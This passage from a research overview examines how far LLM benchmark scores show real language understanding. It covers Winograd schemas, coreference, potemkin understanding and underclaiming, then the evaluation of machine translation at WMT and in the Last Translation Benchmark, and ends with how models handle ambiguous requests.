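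WinoGrande's sentences were unevenly written, and Kocijan and colleagues judge that many items fall far short of Levesque's rules. The program also checked sentences one at a time, so it often removed one member of a pair and left the other. A complete pair is a much stricter test, because a system that ignores the special word gets 50% of single sentences right but never both members of a pair. When a follow-up study required both, the language models of the time scored well below people.

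### From schemas to ordinary pronouns

Levesque's challenge also rested on the assumption that schemas were harder than ordinary pronouns, so a system good at schemas would be good at ordinary pronouns too. Porada and Cheung tested this on 11 datasets, some made up of schemas or similar constructed sentences and others of pronouns from real texts such as news, web forums and Wikipedia. In every case, the system had to choose which of two candidates the pronoun referred to.

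They compared Llama 3.1 70B, which received 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a 2024 specialist system trained on annotated coreference.

| | OntoGUM (mixed real texts) | PreCo (texts from English exams) | Winograd schemas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maverick | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| The two combined | 90% | 95% | 84% |

The LLM did better than Maverick on the schemas but worse on ordinary pronouns, making twice as many errors on PreCo. Scores on the schemas therefore did not predict which of the two strongest systems would do better on real text. Language models usually beat an older system of hand-written rules on both kinds of text, so this result does not show that LLMs are bad at ordinary pronouns in general.

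Porada and Cheung suggest that this is because a system can solve a schema by putting each candidate in place of the pronoun and choosing the more probable sentence, which is close to what models learn in pretraining. In ordinary text, the most natural substitute is not always what the pronoun refers to. They did not test this explanation directly. They did check whether Llama was overlooking gender or number, but adding this information to the input made almost no difference.

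Maverick may lead partly because OntoGUM follows the same annotation guidelines as the data Maverick was trained on. But the pattern also appears on datasets with other guidelines, and on some that are unlikely to be in Llama's training data. Porada and Cheung expect larger models to do better and do not claim that LLMs are incapable of the task.

In the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) describes the conflict as a failure of *convergent validity*. If two tests measure the same ability, they should rank systems in roughly the same order. If they do not, at least one is also measuring something else. Coreference tests conflict partly because researchers define coreference differently, so the same answer can be correct on one dataset and wrong on another.

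Porada also built a test of whether systems judge similar events consistently. If a model rates it plausible that a person knits a sweater, its ratings should not vary erratically when more general words replace "person" or "sweater". The tested models' ratings often did, but those models were built on RoBERTa, so the result is weak evidence about current LLMs.

### Explaining a concept and using it

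The coreference tests compare one benchmark with another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why exams written for people should work on machines at all. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every valid instance and 0 to everything else, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

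f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

Suppose someone believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. Their haikus will all be wrong in the same way, and a couple of questions will reveal the mistake. Exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If a machine can misunderstand it in other ways, it may answer every exam question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of legend.

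GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem using it, and then recognised that its own line did not rhyme. To measure how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

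| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of errors because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled it so that 1 means guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the result. That criticism is fair for the first rate, but the post also halves the other two, which the original table does not label as rescaled.

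The post's more serious objection is that nobody measured people on the same tasks. Students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make. These examples support the claim that some of the failures are strange, but they don't show how much worse the models are than people. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often, and accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly.

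Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring several correct classifications in addition to the definition, but this helped only modestly. Their criterion for success was strict, though. A model had to get ten further questions right, and someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Another of their experiments needs no human baseline because it compares each model with itself. The model produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model was also more consistent than its ordinary one. This looks like real progress on one symptom, but when models had to write new questions, answer them and grade the answers, the reasoning models did no better overall. Each model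 wrote its own questions, so some may have faced harder ones than others.

### Producing text and understanding it

Someone who can write a good summary can normally also recognise one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which its authors presented at a major machine learning conference in 2024, proposes that this does not hold for LLMs. Let g be performance at producing answers for a task t, and u performance at understanding such answers. The hypothesis is that

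g(human, t) = g(model, t) implies u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model write equally well, the person will understand the writing noticeably better.

One set of experiments compared two LLMs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with people on tasks that required either writing an answer or choosing one from a list. Crowdworkers judged whether the written answers were correct. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the LLMs was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both LLMs showed this pattern on 7 of the 13. The gap grew when the wrong options were subtler. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic but only 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

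In the other experiments, models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered such questions more accurately than the models did.

The comparison between producing and choosing answers is imperfect, because many different free answers can count as correct, while a multiple-choice item has only one correct answer and its difficulty depends on how plausible the wrong options are. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. The experiments covered only two LLMs, both now obsolete, so they cannot show that the pattern holds for LLMs in general.

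Other research suggests the opposite. Engineers often have a model write many answers and then use a model to pick the best, which works only if checking is easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models did check better than they produced, but only if they had seen the facts a certain amount during training. It notes that the paradox concerns a different class of tasks, so the two findings can both be right. Either way, a model's good writing is weak evidence that it reads well, and its reading needs to be tested directly.

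### Estimating an ability from many tests

If each benchmark is flawed, researchers can try to extract what many of them have in common. Psychologists do this with *latent factor models*, which explain correlated test scores by a few hidden abilities. Kearns argues that the method breaks down for LLMs because large models beat small ones on almost everything, so the strongest hidden "ability" it finds mostly reflects the number of parameters.

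Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws to predict scores from model size. Kearns objects that their models leave out measurement error, such as mislabelled answers, and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. The thesis combines the two approaches in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error at the last step. Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of LLMs. The combined model described the scores better than the psychologists' model, without the suspicious dominant factor, and predicted results on unseen tests better than the scaling-law model.

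This is useful for finding out which scores generalise. It is also fair to expect a claimed ability such as "reasoning" to predict scores on new tests of it, because the label is of little use otherwise. But scores will also correlate across tests that share a shortcut, and fitting a statistical model to the scores alone cannot establish whether the common factor should be called "understanding".

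### Underclaiming

Researchers can also go wrong by treating old failures as permanent. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which an algorithm added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. Two years later, XLNet's score fell only from 89 to 69, with half the earlier system's error on the altered passages. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems.

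Part of the cause is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on the analysis of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. In one test with few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance on Winograd schemas, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who knew only the BERT papers would have badly underestimated what newer models could do.

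Researchers also build some test sets by keeping only the items that a particular system gets wrong. That system will score zero on the set however good it is, and similar systems will do badly too. Such a set can reveal weaknesses, but scores on it don't measure ability.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for systems that work. Bowman also considers hype a serious problem, but does not think exaggerating failures is a remedy.

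The warning applies to much of the evidence above, because the HANS results are for models from 2019 or earlier and the potemkin experiments used GPT-4o and its contemporaries. These results show that a model can score highly and still fail in odd ways, so a high score does not prove understanding. Today's best systems may not fail in the same ways, however, and the record of such tests gives some reason to expect that many of these failures have gone.

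Still, a newer model's success on an old test is weaker evidence than an earlier model's failure was. Developers can train a model on a known weakness, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, and published test items can end up in training data. A newer model deserves credit for overcoming a weakness when it also succeeds on new items that test for the same weakness in a different form.

People take shortcuts too. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in a 2001 experiment said that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence does not say so. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) finds that LLMs also have more trouble with such sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong first interpretation, so their errors here look somewhat human. Even Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, once misread a "his" in a published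 article and took a nineteenth-century novelist to be writing to his own great-great-grandmother.

Human baselines also include careless mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues gave HANS items to crowdworkers, they excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing at least one trivial control question, such as whether a sentence implies itself. The remaining 95 got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. If a system had scored 76% on HANS, researchers could easily have taken the score as evidence that it lacked understanding.

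BERT's errors had a different pattern from the crowdworkers', though. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate when the word-overlap rule worked (75%) and when it failed (77%), whereas BERT almost always predicted "implied". Since people use shortcuts, understanding cannot require perfection, but that does not make every shortcut equivalent to a human one.

### Evidence beyond a score

If a current LLM scored 100% on HANS, a researcher would still want more evidence that it understands passive sentences. The model should get both items in each pair right, including with new verbs and longer sentences, and its answers should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. It should also use the same information in other tasks, such as answering "who received the money?" or summarising a payment without reversing who paid whom. The test should use new items, in case the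 originals were in the training data, and people should take it under the same conditions, with their errors reported by type as well as in total.

Asking systems to explain their answers could provide more evidence of understanding. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and other researchers suggested requiring systems to justify their answers to Winograd schemas, and Kocijan and colleagues note that models which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. But LLMs have become very good at producing explanations, and the potemkin experiments show that a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. An explanation is therefore better evidence when the system's later answers match it. For example, if a model explains that the passive reverses who pays whom, it should apply that rule to unfamiliar verbs.

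Researchers can also look inside the model to see whether it represents who did what to whom and relies on that representation. Finding the information there doesn't show that the model relies on it, since BERT apparently could tell subjects from objects but did not use the distinction on HANS. A stronger test is to alter the representation and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

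## Is machine translation solved?

Researchers have compared machines with people more carefully on translation than on any other task. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run a public comparison every year since 2006, using texts that are new to the systems. In the 2025 round, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. But the Last Translation Benchmark, from September 2026, contains more than 3,000 mostly short texts that most leading systems get wrong.

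These results are compatible. WMT uses a broad sample of real texts, whereas contributors to the newer benchmark searched for failures. The two also score translations differently, and the scoring method greatly affects the result.

### How evaluators score a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so evaluators cannot check the output against a single correct answer. The oldest automatic metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a *reference translation*, usually one made by a person. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) explains that these metrics penalise correct translations that are worded differently from the reference. Neural metrics such as COMET and MetricX are language models trained further on human quality scores. Some of them compare the translation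 only with the source and need no reference. The newest method is to ask an LLM to grade the translation.

Human evaluation mostly consists of marking errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional annotator highlights each error and labels its type and severity. A formula then turns the labels into a penalty:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

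A passage with one major and two minor errors gets a penalty of 7. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. The annotator marks errors as major or minor, without naming the type, and then chooses a score from 0 to 100. WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, give an example from WMT's 2026 test in which human and automatic scores disagree. The English text describes a racehorse as "travelling beautifully", meaning running well. Google Translate's Czech version uses "travelling" in the sense of going on a journey. Of four translations, it got the lowest human score, 70, but the highest score from an automatic metric, 86. GPT-5.6 Sol's translation, in which the horse ran beautifully, got 100 from the human and 83 from the metric.

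### Why metrics and people disagree

Metrics were easier to trust when systems made obvious mistakes. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested whether scoring methods could rank eight translations of the same passage in the order that human annotators had. The translations came from systems in the 2025 evaluation. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

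τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing gives about 0. The best neural metric reached 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. At 0.05, a metric orders only about 53 pairs in 100 correctly. LLMs that compared two translations at a time reached up to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian. But GPT-5.4 still picked the best of the eight Chinese translations only 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

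Metrics are more reliable over a whole test set than on individual passages, because many of their errors cancel out in the average. A crude metric such as chrF can therefore be good enough to tell a strong system from a weak one. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 contest for evaluation methods. On a measure of how well a method ranks whole systems, where 1 is perfect, chrF scored 0.89 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.92. On a measure for individual passages, chrF scored 0.60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74.

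Some failures are systematic, though, and averaging does not remove them. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo et al., 2026) used seven models to produce up to 26 candidate translations of each document, then used neural metrics to choose the best. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay. Of 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For one of these, a transcript of old film dialogue, a fluent Russian version scored better than every Kazakh one on all three metrics. The metrics estimate translation quality from the source and the output, without separately checking that the output is in the requested language.

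Human judgments of translation quality are also inconsistent. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. English translation experts then revised the scores to produce a final ranking, and the average annotator agreed with it on only 55% of pairs of translations. Almaghout and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about where the errors are. The errors marked by two annotators overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, even though a single shared character counted as a match.

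LLMs agreed with the annotators even less on where the errors were, especially the minor ones. This matters because minor errors increasingly separate the top systems. Almaghout and colleagues tested LLMs that are now at least one generation old, so newer ones may do better. But a gap of a few points on one passage means very little, whether a person or an LLM scores it, so comparisons with human translators are worth taking seriously only when they average over many passages.

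### The 2025 evaluation

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Teams submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from LLMs and online translation services. Humans evaluated the translations for about half of the language pairs. The new target languages with human evaluation included Italian and Korean, as well as Bhojpuri and Maasai, which have far less training data.

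The organisers deliberately made the test harder. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems would translate each document, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality. The English news texts were all opinion pieces, which tend to be more complex than plain reporting. Systems received whole documents, divided into passages of roughly 100 words.

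Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Human translations fell outside the top group in nine of the 15 pairs that included them. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that human translations made the top group in seven of 11 pairs the year before. The share of pairs in which they did so fell from 64% to 40%, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the language pairs and texts changed. The drop also reflects the human baseline, which consists of commissioned translations of uneven quality, so a system that beats it hasn't necessarily beaten the best translator available.

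The 2025 round also gives the clearest example of misleading metric scores for a whole system. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair but one, yet human annotators placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Before the human results were in, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. Picking translations this way raises a system's scores whether or not it improves the translations.

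Speech was the hardest domain, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Literary texts were the easiest, despite literary translation's reputation for being hard. The organisers selected the most difficult passages for speech and news, but they had too little literary material to do the same. The English literary text was just two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether machines can translate a demanding novel.

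Average scores also hide large differences between languages. Kanojia and colleagues took the best-rated translation of each passage in seven of the 2025 language pairs. The mean human scores were:

| Language pair | Best available translation, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| English to Chinese | 98.9 |
| Czech to German | 98.7 |
| English to Japanese | 98.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 95.6 |
| English to Russian | 95.1 |
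| English to Estonian | 88.9 |
| English to Icelandic | 83.4 |

All these figures are too high because they are the best of many noisy scores. No single system did this well, and annotators for some languages may have been stricter than those for others. Even with inflated scores, the Icelandic translations were clearly not flawless. On special test sets in the 2025 round, top systems also had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

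### What changed in 2026

WMT26 (2026), the latest conference, planned to have annotators compare several translations of the same text, which makes small differences easier to see. Systems also received instructions, such as to use a formal tone or a given glossary, and ignoring them counted as an error. For spoken material, annotators judged translations against the original video, so a system that relied on a faulty transcript could lose marks.

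The organisers also changed how human references were made, encouraging translators to edit machine output instead of translating from scratch. Ten language pairs had no human reference. This is partly because human references are expensive, but the organisers would hardly have based references on machine output if they thought machine translation was poor.

One automatic evaluation suggests the change was reasonable. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked all the entries in each language pair with an automatic method. Human-edited machine translations had an average rank of 1.3 across six pairs, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven. Editing may produce a more polished text than a translator's first draft, or the method may rank text higher when it resembles machine output. Because automatic methods can be badly wrong, this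 ranking alone is not good evidence that people translate worse than machines.

The human evaluation tested Kanojia and colleagues' metric-selected translations, which they had entered as a system after fixing the wrong-language problem. In language pairs where the selected translations came mostly from the strongest general models, the entry did about as well as the best systems. Where the metrics had given other models higher scores, the entry was rated up to 17 points below the best systems. Human evaluators therefore saw a large difference in quality that the metrics had not detected.

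### A benchmark built from failures

Zouhar and colleagues wanted a test on which a score of 100% would be meaningful and achievable. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark submit a text, a correct translation and one or more *verification rules*, which state what any translation of that text must get right. The platform shows them output from up to ten systems, and an LLM checks each translation against the rules. A text qualifies only if the human translation passes and all but two of the ten systems fail. Another contributor then checks that the errors matter and that an expert translator could have avoided them with the same information.

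The first version has 3,456 items in 109 languages, collected between May and 1 September 2026. Each item has 1.8 rules on average. About 95% of the items are plain texts, averaging 20 words, and the rest include images, audio or video. English is the source or target language in 87% of the items.

One item is to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". The nurses must be men because they hold a men's record, so the rule forbids *sestra*, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci* ("health workers"), which is slightly less precise but gets the gender right.

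The results below are for a difficult subset of 911 texts. Google's open model Gemma 4 served both as the verifier, which checks whether the rules are met, and as an ordinary LLM judge, which grades overall quality without using the rules. People fluent in both languages graded a sample of 317 items, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

| | Passed every rule | LLM judge, no rules | People, no rules | People, with rules |
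| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translation | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

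The pass rates depend somewhat on which LLM checks the rules. Across six verifier LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 28% to 36%. These results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

The items were selected because most systems fail them, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate of more than half cannot be applied to ordinary translations. When at least eight of ten systems must fail every item, their average pass rate cannot exceed 20%, however well they translate other texts. Contributors also made about ten attempts for each valid submission, which suggests that such texts are not easy to find. However, the texts are also difficult for systems that contributors were not trying to beat. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, which the platform never showed to contributors, passed only 21% and 18%.

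The near-perfect human pass rate also calls for caution, because contributors wrote both the translations and the rules, and an item could enter the benchmark only if its human translation passed. A different translator, seeing only the English sentence about the nurses, might also write *sestry*. Zouhar and colleagues' reviewers judged that an expert could pass each item, but nobody gave the whole benchmark to a new group of professionals, so the gap between 99% and 44% isn't a fair estimate of how much better people translate than machines.

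The last two columns of the table are more informative. Graders rated Gemini's translations only about 4 points below the human ones before seeing the rules, and 23 points below after seeing them. They may have overlooked real errors until someone pointed them out. They may also have noticed some errors but thought them less serious than the contributors did. Either way, a bilingual reader can miss or forgive many of these errors.

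The LLM judge missed almost all of these errors, and graded six of the seven systems in the table either above the human translations or within about a point of them. The judge was Gemma 4, and it scored Gemma 4's own translations especially generously. Zouhar and colleagues found that most LLMs rank their own translations higher than other LLMs do, and that verification rules greatly reduce this bias. A judge that cannot work out that the nurses are men is unlikely to mark *sestry* as an error, but it can easily check for the word if a rule forbids it.

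### What happens when models see the rules

Zouhar and colleagues also gave models the verification rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%.

Some of that jump is trivial. If a rule specifies that "babka" must refer to the pastry, the model no longer has to work out what the word means, so following the rule is not much of a test. With other rules, the model still has to do most of the work, such as coming up with a creative pun when a rule requires one.

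Still, a model that lacked the vocabulary or grammar of the target language could not have followed the rules so often. The models could usually write an acceptable translation but did not notice that the text needed something other than the obvious translation. The experiment with self-written rules supports this reading, because asking models to look for difficulties in general barely helped, and they needed to know which difficulty was there. The organisers of WMT's 2026 task on specialist terms seem to have met a similar problem, since the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives their findings paper the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

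This suggests a practical remedy for some uses. A client who knows that the nurses are men, or that a product name must stay in English, can say so in the instructions. Such instructions do not help when nobody anticipates the problem, which is when people most need a translator's judgment.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in one of the metrics. As the pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, the average score from the reference-free version of MetricX fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.7. Anyone relying on that metric would have concluded that the rules made the translations worse.

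### Newer models and smaller languages

*Hy-MT3* has scores for several models that came out after the Last Translation Benchmark. LLM judges gave all the scores, which is a serious limitation given the evidence above. The table shows two scores for each test. The first is the average score from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and the second is from an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. The LLMs in the table ran in reasoning mode.

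| | WMT26 texts, 20 language pairs | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and five regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 / 83.5 | 96.6 / 89.4 | 92.2 / 67.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 / 81.7 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 / 81.3 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 / 79.2 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 69.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 / 67.0 | 79.4 / 78.4 | 55.8 / 51.0 |

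DeepSeek's lead in the first column is suspicious because the same model supplied half of the grade there. But the OpenAI judge also ranked it first of these five on the WMT26 texts, so self-preference doesn't fully explain the lead. All four LLMs are far ahead of Microsoft's conventional translation service. The differences among the four are too small to rank them without human evaluation.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well on the smaller languages in the second column (93.8) as it did between English and 31 better-supported languages (95.2). Both scores may be inflated, because the test sets come from FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022, and models may have seen some of it in training. In the last column, which includes Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, the two judges' grades for GPT-6.1 Sol are 20 points apart, compared with only about 3 points on the better-supported languages.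 At least one of the judges must be unreliable in these languages, and only people who speak them can tell which. The WMT26 column also leaves out three of the hardest cases, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi.

Language coverage improves quickly when developers work on it. Tencent's earlier translation model, Hy-MT2, officially supported 38 languages, and its 30-billion-parameter version scored 67.8 on translation between English and the 64 lower-resource languages. Its successor supports 102 languages and scored 92.7 with the same number of parameters. The earlier model's low score was therefore due more to its training than to its size. For a language with almost no text to train on, the same effort would probably achieve much less.

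### Which standard translation meets

Judged by task performance, machine translation between major languages is close to solved for ordinary text. Human annotators rated the best systems' output at least as highly as commissioned translations in most of the language pairs that WMT tested in 2025, and stronger models have come out since. The claim does not extend to demanding literature, which WMT barely tested, or to languages like Icelandic, where even the best available translations had visible errors.

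Machine translation does not yet meet the reliability standard. Tencent analysed 5,000 of Hy-MT2's translations of real-world texts from ten domains and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them, and omissions or additions in 21%. *Hy-MT3* reports 43% fewer outputs with mistranslations and 74% fewer with omissions or additions. If "accuracy problem" and "mistranslation" mean roughly the same thing, nearly a third of the new model's outputs still contain one. Many of these errors are surely small, and larger models make fewer. But Hy-MT3 is a specialised translation system from a leading developer, and a contract or a medical leaflet may need every sentence to be right.

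How much the remaining errors matter depends on who reads the output. A professional who edits machine translations can quickly correct *sestry*, and this kind of editing may already produce better texts than translating from scratch. But a user who can't read Czech can't tell that the word has turned two male sprinters into women.

The nurses sentence is close to a Winograd schema, since a reader has to combine a fact about athletics with a choice of word. A system that gets such sentences wrong has failed to use information it was given. The experiment with verification rules shows that it can often use the same information when prompted, so a complete lack of understanding is a poor explanation of the failure.

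## What do the strongest systems still misread?

Outside translation, the best-documented weakness of strong models is that they usually answer one meaning of an ambiguous request without mentioning the others. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still did this in tests published in November 2026. By contrast, GPT-4 had outscored people on standard tests of irony by 2024. For several other failures, the available results cover only older or smaller models, so it is unclear whether the newest ones share them.

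### Sentences with two meanings

"I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can break bad news or express a worry. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a test built from sentences like this. Listing every meaning of a sentence is impractical, since some grammatical analyses produce hundreds of thousands of them, so Liu and colleagues defined ambiguity by its effect on inference. The example contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car" if the speaker is breaking bad news, but leaves the matter open if the speaker is only worried.

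AmbiEnt has 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. For each reading of an ambiguous pair, it includes a rewrite that has only that meaning, such as "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car". When GPT-4 wrote its own rewrites, crowdworkers judged it correct on 32% of a sample of 50, compared with 90% for the dataset's rewrites. GPT-4 was 63% accurate at judging whether statements about possible readings were true, where guessing gives 50%. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, accepting both that the sentence might have either meaning and that each meaning was the only possible one.

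The GPT-4 of 2023 is long obsolete, and it is unclear how current models would do on AmbiEnt. Other, later tests suggest that spotting ambiguity is still hard, at least for smaller models. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters whether questions were ambiguous. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a random clear one, so guessing would score 0.5. On text questions, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and the largest did no better than the smallest.

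A common alternative is to have a model rephrase the question several times and see whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues point out that a model rephrasing an ambiguous question tends to settle on one meaning, which removes the ambiguity the test is meant to detect. They instead made small mechanical changes, such as substituting a synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is". This usually worked better, but the best score on text questions was still only 0.65.

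Models can also treat clear sentences as ambiguous. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", "she" could be either woman, but in most sentences the context settles what a pronoun refers to. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on both kinds of sentence. With one prompt, o3 detected 84% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 36% of the clear ones correctly. With another, it detected 73% and answered 42% correctly. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the model also does well on clear sentences.

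Models do much better when the prompt states that a text is ambiguous. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which each business task contained exactly three types of ambiguity. The prompt stated this number, and the models had a taxonomy to choose from. Of the types each model named, 88% were correct for GPT-5.1, 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures overstate the models' ability, because they were told how many types to find, and it is harder to decide whether a text is ambiguous at all.

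### Requests that need a question

Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" could mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. A helpful assistant could ask which one, or answer for all three. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked clarifying questions most often did so only about 5% of the time. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

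Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The evidence that they recognise it is the weaker part. Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones and often called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from overusing that label. Their failure to act on ambiguity is well supported, but the newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

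Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested newer models on questions of fact, database queries and requests for charts. They created a simulated user for each reading of each request. Each user had a short list of preferences, such as using "senior" employees to mean the oldest ones, and revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgment. A conversation counted as clean if the model made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions.

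| Share of clean conversations | Questions of fact | Database queries | Charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4, told to ask about ambiguities | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with a tuned prompt | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| Always guessing a valid reading | 31.3% | 42.4% | 33.2% |

The last row is calculated from the design of the test, not measured. For example, the test turned 1,142 questions of fact into 3,649 conversations, one per reading. A system that always picks a valid reading without asking satisfies exactly one simulated user per question, so 31.3% of its conversations are clean. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also scored about 31.3% on the questions of fact, which suggests that they mostly guessed. Their lower scores on charts suggest that their first attempt often matched none of the listed readings.

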